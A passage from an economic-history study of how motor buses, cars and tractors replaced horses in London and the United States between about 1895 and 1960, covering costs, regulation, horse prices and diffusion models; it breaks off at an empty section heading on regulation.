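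The pause was also financial. About a quarter of motor buses were off the road at any time in early 1907, whereas a horse bus needed at most three weeks a year for overhaul. Rival companies crowded onto the same busy streets, and one observer counted 270 motor buses an hour going one way along the Strand. On quieter routes, motor buses often earned too little. The London and District company tried them between Putney and Brondesbury but took only sixpence a mile. It soon withdrew them except on Sundays, while the General's horse buses continued there. Many small operators went bankrupt. In 1908 the General absorbed Vanguard and the Road Car Company.

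### The General's switch and the B-type

The General's large fleet at first helped it keep its horses. When motor buses took passengers from its Cricklewood route, it cut the horse buses there from 48 to 20 and moved the rest to other routes. Commercial Motor's *121 years of London buses* dates the whole replacement from 1910, but the General was already withdrawing some horse buses in 1906.

After the merger, the General had enough motor buses to learn from the faults of many makes, and enough future orders to justify a factory. Its chief engineer, Frank Searle, wanted a vehicle rugged enough to withstand constant stopping and starting. The company introduced the X-type in 1909 and the B-type in 1910, a 34-seat double-decker that it mass-produced at Walthamstow in north-east London. The London Transport Museum's *The motor bus* describes the B-type as relatively quiet, trouble-free and easy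 to maintain. By April 1911 the company had about 900 motor buses running and another 500 under construction, according to *London Traffic*, a newspaper report. It ran its last horse bus on 25 October 1911, about a year after introducing the B-type.

The General's £100 shares rose from £18 in December 1909 to £400 in June 1912, according to Commercial Motor's *The Development Since the Year 1909 of Self-propelled Public-service Vehicles* (1913). Its author, the magazine's editor Edward Shrapnell-Smith, put the full cost of a motor bus at 7.3 pence a mile and an electric tram at 11.2 pence. He favoured motor buses, but the share price supports his view that they had become very profitable. The owner of London's electric underground railways bought the General in 1912.

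Tilling ran London's last horse bus on 4 August 1914. At the end of 1913 the city had 3,522 licensed buses, according to Hansard (1925), almost exactly the number of horse buses in service nine years earlier.

Fleet ownership made the last stage of this replacement very fast. One company could design a bus, build thousands and retire its horses in a year, without persuading thousands of separate owners. But the largest fleet owner was slow to start, and competition from Vanguard gave it a strong reason to hurry. Tilling's managers expected that new companies would find no room in London if the old ones converted their fleets, which gave the old companies another reason to act early.

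Horses still made most of London's deliveries in 1914, according to the London Transport Museum's *On the Surface 1900-1945*. Delivery businesses varied greatly in size, and many had only a few carts. A bus covered many miles a day on a busy route, so it gained more from speed than a cart that stopped at every door. Either the size of delivery businesses or the smaller benefit from speed could explain why motors replaced horses on buses first.

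### Police approval

Every London bus needed a licence from the Metropolitan Police, who inspected it each year after an overhaul. Breakdowns and accidents led them to enforce limits on size, weight and speed. In January 1906 they issued conditions that a new motor bus had to meet to get a certificate of fitness. By September they were planning to add more conditions, though they left the chassis measurements unchanged so that owners would not have to replace vehicles that already complied. Commercial Motor's *The Motor Omnibus World* expected some of the detailed changes to cause trouble, and pointed out that the notice did not name the Act authorising it.

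The police licensing rules caused some delay. Searle's first X-type was complete on 12 August 1909 but did not receive its licence until just before Christmas, and those four months mattered to a company about to re-equip its whole fleet. But the police had licensed more than a thousand motor buses by July 1908, so they were not keeping motor buses off the streets. When London ended 1905 with fewer motor buses than Commercial Motor had predicted, the magazine blamed late deliveries from manufacturers. The longer pause from 1908 to 1910 followed heavy losses and a merger, and it explains the survival of horse buses better than a few months of inspection does.

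The rules probably also improved the design. The easiest way to stop a bus breaking is to make its parts heavier, but the weight limit forced engineers to find better parts instead. A lighter bus also did less damage to the road. However, a quarter of operators' buses were out of use, so Searle would have needed a tougher vehicle under any rules. The rules were also not the only reason to reduce noise. The earliest motor buses rattled badly, and the much quieter B-type suited passengers and residents as well as the police.

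The police delayed some models by months and probably made the buses that entered service safer and lighter. They also banned roofs over the top deck, where 18 of the B-type's 34 passengers sat, so Londoners rode upstairs in the rain until the 1920s.

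## Cars and town horses in the United States, 1895 to 1930

Town horses were horses and mules kept off farms, mostly for hauling goods and passengers. The United States had about 3.45 million of them in 1910 and perhaps 300,000 in 1930. Over the same twenty years, the number of cars rose from under half a million to 23 million. Town horses belonged to so many different owners that no American company could replace them the way the General had replaced its bus horses in London. Carriers, shopkeepers, doctors and families each decided when to switch, under state and city rules.

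### From recreation to transport

According to Nakicenovic, the United States had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, 90 in 1897 and 8,000 in 1900. Their owners drove them mainly for fun, and "pleasure car" became a common name for any private car.

In *The Road to the Model T*, Christopher Wells (2007) divides early buyers into two groups. "Mobility-minded" buyers compared the car with every other way of travelling and wanted speed and range. After 1902, American makers sold them large cars based on French and German designs. "Horse-minded" buyers wanted a machine to do a horse's work. Makers built them the runabout, a light two-seater with a small engine at the back, and the high-wheeler, which was basically a motorised farm wagon and cost between $250 and $950. The curved-dash Oldsmobile, a $650 runabout, led the industry with 4,000 sales in 1903.

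The historian James Flink reports in *The Car Culture* that the average price of cars from one large group of manufacturers rose from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905. Makers could sell everything they built, so most preferred expensive models with a larger profit on each. After 1905 they began to run out of rich customers and turned to the middle class and to farmers. Henry Ford's Model N sold for $600 in 1906 and 1907, and his Model T followed in 1908.

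In Muncie, Indiana, a carriage maker estimated that about 125 families owned a horse and buggy in 1890, nearly all of them business people. By about 1906, the city and its surrounding county had about 200 cars. By 1907, according to Flink, cautious bankers worried about how many people were mortgaging their homes to buy cars. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* puts the number of cars on American roads at under 200,000 in 1908 and about 3.5 million in 1917.

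### State and local restrictions

The American law closest to the Red Flag Act came from Vermont. In 1894 the state legislature required anyone in charge of a vehicle "propelled by steam" to have a person "of mature age" walk at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead and warn other road users. This was more than three times the British distance of 1865. At night, the person had to carry a red light. The law's text, as given in VTDigger's *Then Again* (2022), does not mention a flag, although many people call it a red flag law.

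Vermont's first car arrived in 1898, when a Burlington doctor bought a Stanley steamer. The law covered his car but, read literally, not cars that ran on petrol. The legislature seems to have repealed it in 1900, though the date is poorly documented. If so, the law applied to very few cars, for about two years. By 1903 the state had ordinary speed limits of 6 miles an hour in towns and villages and 15 elsewhere. That year Horatio Nelson Jackson, another Burlington doctor, became the first person to drive across the country. He was fined $6 for speeding when he got home.

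Most American restrictions on cars were speed limits. Connecticut set the first one, according to the New England Historical Society's *Connecticut Cracks Down on the Horseless Carriage With the 1st Speed Limit*. Flink found that by 1902 only four states had special rules for cars, and none had a limit below 15 miles an hour on the open road. Speed limits in cities were usually 6 to 8 miles an hour in business districts and 10 to 12 elsewhere, about as fast as horse-drawn vehicles could go. By 1906 most states had limits of 20 to 25 miles an hour on open roads. Flink considers 1905 and 1906 the strictest years, after which the limits became steadily looser.

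States also began to register cars, starting with New York in 1901, and 36 of them required registration by 1910. Few tested drivers. In 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and in most of them a person could get one by post.

Motorists' clubs lobbied hard over these laws, and Flink concludes that state and local rules usually reflected the clubs' views. From 1905 the American Automobile Association and a manufacturers' association also sought a single federal law, but their bills died in committee because members of Congress doubted that one was necessary or constitutional.

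The strongest opposition to cars came from the countryside, where they killed livestock, frightened horses and covered crops and houses with dust. Farm and Dairy reports that some rural counties banned cars from local roads, and that farmers stretched chains and cables across roads, dug ditches and scattered tacks and broken glass. It is unclear how long the bans lasted. Flink says that rural hostility was local, aimed at reckless drivers and largely confined to 1904 to 1906. He was arguing against motor-industry histories that exaggerated public resistance, so he may have understated it. Cables across roads could also wreck careful drivers' cars. But in November 1905 the National Grange, the farmers' main national organisation, resolved that the car was an innovation that "must be accepted", and farmers soon became important customers.

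Joseph Battell, a rich horse breeder in the Vermont legislature, introduced a bill to ban cars from the road past his inn. When the bill failed, he put barriers and debris on the road. According to VTDigger, the legislature responded by making this a crime.

The best-known American anti-car law is probably a joke. Jalopnik's *This Governor Vetoed America's Worst Automotive Law* reports that in 1896 the Pennsylvania legislature unanimously passed a bill requiring drivers who met livestock to stop, take the vehicle apart as fast as possible and hide the pieces behind bushes. In this account the governor vetoed the bill, so it never became law.

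Almost the same rule appears in a comic list that American newspapers credited to a "Farmers' Anti-Automobile Society". A Kansas paper printed the list as the Latham Mirror's *Rules of the Road* (1913). A copy with the same title, from a Utah newspaper collection, requires the driver to "conceal the parts in the grass". Other rules keep the speed limit secret and require owners to repaint their cars to match the season. A local history article, *Early (and Absurd) Pennsylvania Automobile Laws*, says it is unclear whether the society's requests became law. Most likely, someone later mistook the joke for a real bill.

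City governments did not force horses out either. In 1908 the magazine writer Harold Bolce estimated that New York lost about $100 million a year by not banning them. According to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*, he blamed dust, mostly from manure, for 20,000 deaths a year, put a money value on those lives and added the costs of hospitals, street cleaning and traffic jams. For 120,000 horses, his estimate comes to more than $800 per horse each year, several times the price of a horse. No city banned horses completely, though many later kept them off certain streets.

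### Whether the restrictions reduced sales

It is hard to find any effect of these laws on sales. The number of motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to just under 80,000 in 1905 and 458,500 in 1910, which is growth of nearly 60 percent a year in the first five years and just over 40 percent a year in the next five. Growth slowed as speed limits became looser, but growth rates usually fall as a market gets larger, so this does not mean that strict limits helped sales. There is also no sign that they did much harm.

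Supply was also limited. In 1903 one of the first investors in the Ford Motor Company wrote that every car factory in Detroit had already sold its entire output. Entries in the Glidden tours, a series of reliability runs, fell from 49 in 1907 to 13 in 1909. An official explained that manufacturers could not meet the demand they already had and did not need the advertising. If a speed limit put off some buyers in such a market, others would have bought the cars instead.

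Vermont should show an effect if any state does. In 1906 it had 373 cars and about 350,000 people, or one car for every 940 people. The whole country had at most one for every 1,050 people in 1905. Vermont was no more than about a year behind the national average, and a rural state with poor roads might have been that far behind without any special law. This comparison would not show the effect of a local ban or a rule that lasted only a year or two, though these could well have delayed some purchases.

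### What a horse and a car cost

The table below compares costs for a family that drove 3,000 miles a year, or ten miles a day for 300 days, which one horse could do. A trade magazine implied in 1903 that a good horse and buggy cost about $400, which the table spreads over ten years. Feed and care are estimated at about $125 a year, because tram companies paid $125 for a horse and Foreman-Peck's rule is that a year's keep cost about as much as the horse.

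The cars last five years, as in the earlier comparison for Britain. They do 16 miles to the gallon, and petrol costs 15 cents a gallon. Running costs are the same in every column so that the table shows only the effect of the car's price. The Model T prices are from 1908 and 1923, the closest available to 1910 and 1920.

| | Horse and buggy | Oldsmobile, 1901 | Model T, 1908 | Model T, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
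| Purchase price | $400 | $650 | $850 | $298 |
| Purchase price per year of use | $40 | $130 | $170 | $60 |
| Feed and care, or petrol, per year | $125 | $28 | $28 | $28 |
| Total per year, before car tyres and repairs | $165 | $158 | $198 | $88 |

In 1901 the Oldsmobile cost $7 a year less than the horse before tyres and repairs, which would have cost many times that. The Model T of 1908 was a better and larger car, but it cost $33 a year more than the horse even without repairs. By 1913 its price had fallen to just over $600, which brought its annual cost to about $148. At the 1923 price, the owner could spend $77 a year on tyres and repairs before the car cost more than the horse.

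The First World War raised the prices of both feed and fuel. If all the running costs in the table had doubled by 1923, the horse would have cost $290 a year and the car $116, so the car's advantage would have been larger.

The result also depends on how far people drove. A family that covered 6,000 miles a year would probably have needed a second horse, at an extra $137 or so a year. Driving that far in a car added only $28 for petrol. The 1908 Model T would then have cost the family $226 and the horses about $302, so the car was cheaper if repairs came to less than about $76. People who drove a lot could save money by switching years before ordinary families could. Flink reports that tests at the time found that a car did about three times as much work as a horse for the same running costs, but that the average owner did not drive enough to benefit.

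Until the early 1920s the industry sold cars for cash and disliked instalment plans, so buyers also had to pay the whole price at once. A family in 1908 needed $850 for a Model T, while an old horse and a plain buggy could cost well under $400. The price cuts therefore allowed people to buy a car who could have afforded to run one earlier but could not have saved the purchase price.

### Roads, repairs and fuel

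American roads were very bad for cars, and almost none outside the cities were paved. According to Nakicenovic, 8 percent of roads were surfaced in 1905 and about half in the 1940s, counting surfaces such as stone and wood. Cars therefore spread across the country long before most roads were suitable for them. The early surfaced roads were built mainly for horses, since in 1905 the country had more than forty town horses for every motor vehicle.

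Manufacturers adapted their cars to the roads. European designers set the body low to keep a car stable in fast corners, but on an American country road a low body could scrape the ridge between two deep ruts. High-wheelers cleared the ridge, but they vibrated so much that nuts often shook loose. Wells argues that historians have concentrated on how cheaply Ford made the Model T and overlooked its design. In his view, it was a new kind of car, light enough for bad roads and practical enough to appeal to both horse-minded and mobility-minded buyers. In 1923 the Model T made up almost 55 percent of American car production.

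Reliability improved quickly after the Chicago trial of 1895, which most of the vehicles failed to finish. In 1905, 27 of the 34 cars in the first Glidden tour completed its 870 miles. Long journeys could be expensive. According to VTDigger, Jackson spent about $8,000 on his drive across the country in 1903, including the car, many repairs and the wages of a mechanic who travelled with him. Starting a petrol engine by hand could break the driver's arm until an effective electric starter appeared on the 1912 Cadillac. By about 1909, some livery stables, which hired out and boarded horses, were becoming garages.

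Petrol cars outsold electric ones partly because they were easier to refuel. Early electric cars could go only about 25 miles between charges, and few cities had many places to charge them. Invention & Technology reports that oil companies set up fuel outlets aggressively, while electricity companies saw little profit in cars. One power station manager estimated that charging an electric truck for a year would bring in no more money than supplying eighteen electric irons. Electric cars were also expensive, at an average of $2,800 in 1913. By 1917, fewer than 50,000 of the country's 3.5 million cars were electric.

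### The decline of town horses

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give 3.45 million town horses in 1910, an estimated 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. If r is the yearly rate of decline, then between 1910 and 1920

3.45 × (1 − r)^10 = 2.13

which gives r = 0.047, or about 5 percent a year. The same calculation for the five years from 1920 to 1925 gives 0.29, or 29 percent a year.

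Most city horses pulled goods or did other commercial work. American Heritage cites a magazine writer who claimed that a good motor truck did two and a half times as much work as a horse in the same time and caused a quarter of the congestion.

If a working horse lasted ten to twelve years, owners had to replace roughly 9 percent of their horses each year to keep the same number. Between 1910 and 1920 the number fell by only 5 percent a year, so owners were still buying about half as many horses as they needed to replace those that wore out. For the number to fall by 29 percent a year, they must also have been getting rid of horses that could still work, unless most town horses had much shorter lives, as tram horses did.

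The 1925 figure, which Olmstead and Rhode take from a later book, is an estimate by C. L. Harlan of the Department of Agriculture and may be too low. Olmstead and Rhode report that feed for horses and mules off farms took up 14 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 2 million in 1930. If the number of town horses fell at its average rate, the country had about 2.7 million in 1915, so each needed about 5.2 acres. At 5.2 acres each, 2 million acres would have fed about 390,000 horses in 1930, compared with Nakicenovic's figure of 300,000 for that year.

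If Harlan was right, the rapid decline almost stopped in 1925. This is possible, because the remaining horses may have done work that motor vehicles did badly. But if the number fell at a steady rate from 2.13 million in 1920 to 300,000 in 1930, the decline was about 18 percent a year, and about 800,000 horses were left in 1925. Either way, the number of town horses fell several times faster in the early 1920s than in the previous decade, though the rate of 29 percent is much less certain.

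### Nakicenovic's fit

Nakicenovic treated the change as competition between cars and town horses. He took the number of registered cars from an industry yearbook, left out trucks and buses, and used the number of horses and mules off farms to represent horse-drawn vehicles. On a logistic curve, cars reached 1 percent of the combined total shortly after 1900 and 50 percent in 1917. By 1930, there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses, and the replacement was essentially complete.

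The ratio of cars to horses therefore rose from 1 in 1917 to about 77 in 1930. This implies a takeover time of about 13 years, with cars rising from 10 percent of the combined number of cars and horses in about 1910 to 90 percent in about 1924.

The curve agrees fairly well with other counts. The 458,500 motor vehicles and 3.45 million town horses of 1910 give a motor share of 12 percent, against about 9 percent on the curve. Nakicenovic called his result "by no means conclusive" and acknowledged that the horse counts were inaccurate and unevenly spaced, and that many vehicles had more than one horse.

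A more serious weakness of the fit is that the curve mostly reflects growth in the number of cars and depends much on the decline of horses only near the end. If the number of town horses had stayed at its 1910 level, cars would still have reached half of the combined total in about 1917, when there were about 3.5 million cars, and 87 percent in 1930, when there were 23 million.

Nakicenovic also argued that the combined number of horses and cars grew smoothly, at about 4.2 percent a year from 1850 to the 1980s. He inferred that cars first replaced horses and that growth in car numbers then slowed to the normal rate for road vehicles. But his own figures rise from about 3.4 million horses and motor vehicles in 1905 to 23.3 million in 1930, or 8 percent a year. In those years cars created much new travel as well as replacing horses. The Great Depression is another obvious explanation for the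 slower growth after 1930.

### Geels's objections

Frank Geels argued in *The Dynamics of Transitions in Socio-technical Systems* (2005) that the first cars were for racing, touring and other recreation, and did not compete with horses. Cars took over everyday transport only later.

Much of the American evidence supports Geels. As late as 1908, a magazine writer said that cars had succeeded "almost wholly as pleasure vehicles". But Wells shows that Geels's account leaves out a large group of buyers. People who bought runabouts and high-wheelers often wanted a substitute for a horse and buggy, and these cars did everyday jobs competently. Doctors, among the first buyers in most towns, also used cars for work they had done with horses. Some competition with horses therefore began in the early 1900s, though it involved few vehicles.

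Geels also argued that electric trams and bicycles came between the horse and the car. Trams had taken over almost all street railway work by 1902, before cars were common. The horses they replaced were a small part of the total. In 1890 the street railways of New York and Brooklyn used about 22,000 horses and mules, according to American Heritage, and those of Philadelphia and Chicago used about 10,000 between them. Trams had a greater effect on passenger travel than on horse numbers, because many people who later bought a car had been travelling by tram and had never owned a horse.

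Bicycles prepared the market for cars by getting people used to a private machine that could take them wherever they liked. In 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of both bicycles and cars, said that his 15,000 bicycle agents were "fairly howling" for cars. The car industry could use these agents' shops and sell to their customers.

A two-competitor formula cannot represent a person who went from walking to a bicycle, then a tram, then a car. Nakicenovic had a version for several competitors and applied it to fuels and to intercity travel after 1950, but he left out urban transport because the statistics were lacking.

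The fit is still useful for its dates, which show that cars outnumbered town horses by about 1917 and that few town horses were left by 1930. The horse counts suggest that town horses took between 15 and 20 years to fall to a tenth of their 1910 number. These counts are better evidence of how long cars took to displace horses than the fit's 13-year takeover time, which does not measure this. Trucks, which the fit excludes, must have replaced many of these horses, since most of them had been pulling goods.

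## Tractors and farm horses in the United States, 1910 to 1960

American farms had 24.2 million horses and mules in 1910, about seven times as many as the towns. By 1930 few town horses were left, but farms still had 19.1 million horses and mules, and the number did not fall to 3 million until about 1960. Farms were slower to replace horses even though tractors ran on the same kind of petrol engine as cars and trucks. Most town horses did one job, pulling loads along streets, which a truck could take over completely. A farm horse ploughed, planted, weeded, mowed and hauled, and no tractor could do all of these jobs until the mid-1920s. A farmer who needed horses for even one of them had to feed them all year.

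### Horse and tractor numbers

The counts up to 1950 in the table below come from a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) survey of farm machinery. The last column is Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of tractors' share of the power available for pulling farm machinery. The 1960 figures are also theirs.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
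| 1910 | 24.2 million | 1,000 | Almost none |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | 85,000 | Not known |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 246,000 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 920,000 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | About 3 million | Over 4.5 million | 97% |

The 1918 figure is the peak for animals of all ages. The number of working animals (those aged three and over) peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, as the last large crops of colts grew up.

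Between 1920 and 1950 the ratio of tractor power to animal power rose from 0.12 to 7.1. The logistic formula converts this rise into a takeover time of about 32 years, compared with about ten years for electric trams on American street railways.

Counting tractors and animals puts the change later, because one tractor did the work of several horses. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules until about 1954, when the census found 4.1 million animals. Southeast AgNet (2026) gives 4.69 million tractors for that year, while *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) gives 4.3 million.

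The USDA estimated that each tractor in use in 1952 had displaced about 3.5 working animals. It calculated how many animals farms would have needed at the 1920 ratio of animals to harvested land, subtracted the number they actually had, and divided the difference by the number of tractors. This method credits tractors with some horses that cars and trucks replaced. Farms already had more than 2 million cars in 1920.

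### What each tractor could do

Manufacturers sold the first petrol tractors in 1902. According to the economic historian William White, these machines weighed between 20,000 and 30,000 pounds. They could pull a plough or drive a threshing machine with a belt, but their weight confined them to hard, dry ground. Ploughing, the heaviest job of the year, took about 60 percent of the power a wheat crop needed. Farmers often kept one or two extra horses for it, and a tractor that could only plough replaced only those horses.

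The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor. It was small, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. It could pull harrows and grain-harvesting machines as well as ploughs. But corn farmers had to pull a cultivator between the rows several times a season to kill weeds, and the Fordson was too low to do this without destroying the crop.

Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study which found that tractors like the Fordson could do 77 percent of the field operations for wheat and similar grains, but only 38 percent for row crops. The remaining jobs on a corn farm took four to six horses, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. A corn farmer who bought a Fordson could therefore sell a horse or two at most.

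International Harvester made 214 of its Farmall tractors in 1924 and put the model on general sale the next year. The Farmall was the first general-purpose tractor, meaning one that could cultivate between rows of growing crops as well as plough. It stood high off the ground, and its owner could adjust the distance between the wheels to fit the rows. In 1921 the company's executives had voted to stop funding the project, which had no counterpart at Ford, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept it going.

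Other improvements let tractors do more jobs. The power take-off, which International Harvester introduced in the early 1920s, was a shaft that carried power from the tractor's engine to the machine behind it, such as a mower or harvester. Deere's power lift of 1927 raised the implement before each turn, which farmers had done by hand. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, let a tractor travel faster, haul loads and work fields far apart. Within six years, 95 percent of new tractors had them. In 1934 International Harvester brought out a smaller general-purpose tractor that could replace the only horse or mule on a small farm.

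Tractors also became more reliable. Roy Bainer, an early owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.

Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any job. Until then, many farmers kept horses alongside their tractors. In 1940, about four fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

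### Wheat counties and corn counties

If tractors spread slowly because they could not yet do some farm jobs, they should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and reached corn country only after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census data for about 1,000 counties in twelve Midwestern states. He compared how fast the share of farms with a tractor rose in counties with different amounts of wheat and corn. He used 1925 crops so that the spread of tractors could not have influenced what farmers planted.

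From 1925 to 1930, the share of a county's farms with a tractor rose by an additional 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of its farmland in wheat. The amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and over the full period from 1925 to 1940, tractor ownership rose at similar rates in wheat and corn counties.

Much else changed in corn country in the 1930s, but the result held when Gross adjusted for farm finances, government aid and farm size. The ages of the tractors also support the result. Among farms with a tractor in 1940, those in wheat counties were much more likely to have one made before 1930, while those in corn counties were much more likely to have one made after 1935.

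Mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor to run, also spread in these years. But in 1940 only about 10 percent of Iowa farms had a harvester, while 55 percent had a tractor.

Gross estimates that tractor ownership in the Midwest would have been about 26 percent higher in 1930 if early models had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country. About a quarter of Midwestern farms had a tractor then, so the share would still have been under a third. The limits of early tractors explain why corn farmers waited longer than wheat farmers, but not why most farms in the region had no tractor.

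### Why horses became cheaper

Olmstead and Rhode found part of the answer in the market for horses. Horses work for many years, so their supply cannot shrink quickly when demand falls. Instead, their price falls until someone finds them worth using. Frame (1927) reported in *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, a circular for Missouri farmers, that the average price of a horse fell from $130 in 1915 to $78 in 1925. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by more than half. Tractors became much cheaper in the 1910s and early 1920s, but horse prices fell almost as fast.

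Feed became cheaper too. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and when a tractor replaced it, the farmer could use that land to grow food for sale. The cropland that fed horses and mules, in town and country, shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 65 million in 1930. The additional crops pushed down farm prices, including the price of feed, so each farmer who switched to a tractor made horses slightly cheaper to keep for everyone who had not. Feed made up 72 percent of the cost of keeping a horse on the Illinois farms studied in *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921).

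The South provides good evidence that prices moved in this way. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Southern tractors were too rare to have caused the fall, but the market for horses was national, and northern farms and cities were getting rid of theirs. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South to keep them off the local market. When tractors suitable for cotton arrived, they had to compete with very cheap animals.

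Tractors were only one cause of the fall in horse prices. Frame also blamed the farm slump of the 1920s and a long cycle in which horses were expensive for ten to twelve years and then cheap for about as long. If the cycle was the main cause, prices would recover. Frame thought that farmers who could raise colts cheaply would probably make money on those bred in 1927, and did not expect horses to disappear from farms in the near future.

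### Why owners kept healthy horses

A farmer who already had healthy horses had another reason to wait. Suppose a farm needs either one tractor or four horses. A tractor costs $800, lasts eight years and needs $240 of fuel and repairs a year. A young horse costs $150, works for ten years and needs $75 of feed and care a year. One farmer has no horses. Another has four healthy horses that can work for five more years and would sell for $25 each. The table leaves out interest.

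| | Buy a tractor | Buy four young horses | Keep four healthy horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, or sale price given up, per year of use | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Fuel and repairs, or feed and care, per year | $240 | $300 | $300 |
| Total per year | $340 | $360 | $320 |

The farmer without horses saves $20 a year by buying the tractor, while the farmer who already has horses saves $20 a year by keeping them until they wear out. The cost of buying or raising the horses no longer affects the second farmer's choice, because selling them would bring in only $100.

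The result depends on the horses' low sale price and on the price of feed. If the four horses would sell for $75 each, keeping them would mean giving up $300, or $60 for each year of work they had left. They would then cost $360 a year in total, and their owner would do better to sell them and buy the tractor. If cheaper feed cut the cost of keeping four horses to $270, young horses would cost $330 a year in total, and even the farmer without horses would buy them instead of a tractor.

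A farmer who needed horses could also buy someone else's old ones, but this only moved horses from one farm to another. Breeders still had to raise enough colts to maintain the total number.

For this reason, Olmstead and Rhode studied breeding. They divided the price of a mature horse by the cost of raising a colt and called the ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of replacing it. When the ratio is below 1, a breeder loses money. They took the cost of raising a colt from a 1912 government survey and estimated it for other years from the prices of feed, labour and land. They compared yearly changes in the ratio with changes in colts' share of all horses and mules between 1914 and 1960. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the breeding rate by 7 to 9 percent.

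Breeders cut back long before most farmers bought a tractor. Farms had 1.6 million colts under a year old in 1920 but fewer than 600,000 in 1930. The average horse or mule was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935. From the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Tractors had largely replaced horses as the source of new power within ten years of the Fordson's introduction, but animals still supplied 60 percent of all pulling power in 1930.

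The number of farm horses and mules fell by about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940 and by 6 percent a year in the 1940s. It fell by 10 percent a year between 1950 and 1958, when 3.3 million were left, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). Roughly 10 percent of working horses wore out each year, so farmers as a whole hardly ever got rid of horses faster than the animals wore out, unlike town owners in the 1920s.

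One likely reason is that many farmers had pasture and grew their own feed, while town owners had to buy feed. Olmstead and Rhode add that many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. In 1940 only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

### Wages, better tractors, farm size and credit

Steckel and White estimate that by 1954 mechanised farming was saving the country the equivalent of 8 percent of its national output, compared with the farming methods of 1910. Economists have proposed several other reasons why farmers were slow to replace horses with tractors despite such large gains.

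Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, emphasise wages and better tractors in explaining the switch from horses. Horses needed more labour than tractors to do the same work, so low wages favoured horses. Real farm wages barely changed from 1910 to 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractor numbers fit this pattern after 1930, staying at about a million from 1931 to 1935 and more than doubling in the 1940s. Horse breeding even recovered a little in the 1930s.

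Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely and always choose the most profitable mix. With actual wages and prices, the model closely reproduced the growth in the number of tractors, and they concluded that farmers had not been slow to adopt tractors. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s.

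They also estimate that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its real price rose only modestly. The price for a given quality therefore fell by about a third. When they left the improvement in quality out of the model, it predicted far too few tractors.

This work conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's on the importance of horse prices. In the model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level had "hardly any effect" on the number of tractors, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. This is consistent with the Illinois accounts, in which most of the cost was feed. The result weakens Olmstead and Rhode's argument about horse prices, but not their argument about feed, which the test did not cover.

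The model fits the data partly because Manuelli and Seshadri adjusted farm productivity to make its farm output match the real figures. Horses also disappeared faster in the model after 1940 than in reality, perhaps because real owners kept animals they already had. Gross objects that the model gives tractors a single level of quality for the whole country, although a tractor that suited a wheat farm in 1925 could not weed corn.

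Farm size is another explanation. A tractor cost the same to buy however little its owner used it, so a large farm could spread the cost over more acres. Many studies have therefore calculated the smallest farm on which a tractor would pay for itself.

Farmers could change the size of their farms. In a 1916 survey, about a third of the Illinois owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of about 120 acres each. Owners could also use their tractors to do paid work for neighbours, as at least 40 percent did between 1915 and 1922, so a small farm could use a tractor without buying one.

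Olmstead and Rhode used state figures from 1920 to 1959 to estimate two effects separately, and found that larger farms increased tractor ownership and that tractors increased farm size. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without by about 8 percent. But average farm size grew so little that, on a logarithmic scale, it accounts for only about 8 percent of the rise in this ratio. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22 percent. Most of the rest came from changes over time that the other variables did not capture, including better tractors and the spread of information, but the method cannot separate their effects.

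In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Clarke (1991) calculated that in 1929 a tractor would have saved money on a Corn Belt farm of 100 acres or more. Only about half of these farms had one because, she argues, the other farmers were short of cash and could not borrow on good terms. The share of Corn Belt farmers with a tractor rose from 25 to 40 percent during the Depression, which Clarke attributes to the price supports and loans of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's recovery programme.

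Gross doubts that credit was the main obstacle. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s, despite a wave of mortgage foreclosures there. About 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, so many farmers without a tractor had bought another expensive machine. His results for corn counties also held after he adjusted for New Deal spending. But the comparison with cars does not rule out a shortage of credit, because a car was useful to any farm family, while the tractors of the 1920s did not suit corn. Some farmers who should have bought a tractor by Clarke's calculation may also have been right to wait because their horses were healthy.

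### The small role of regulation

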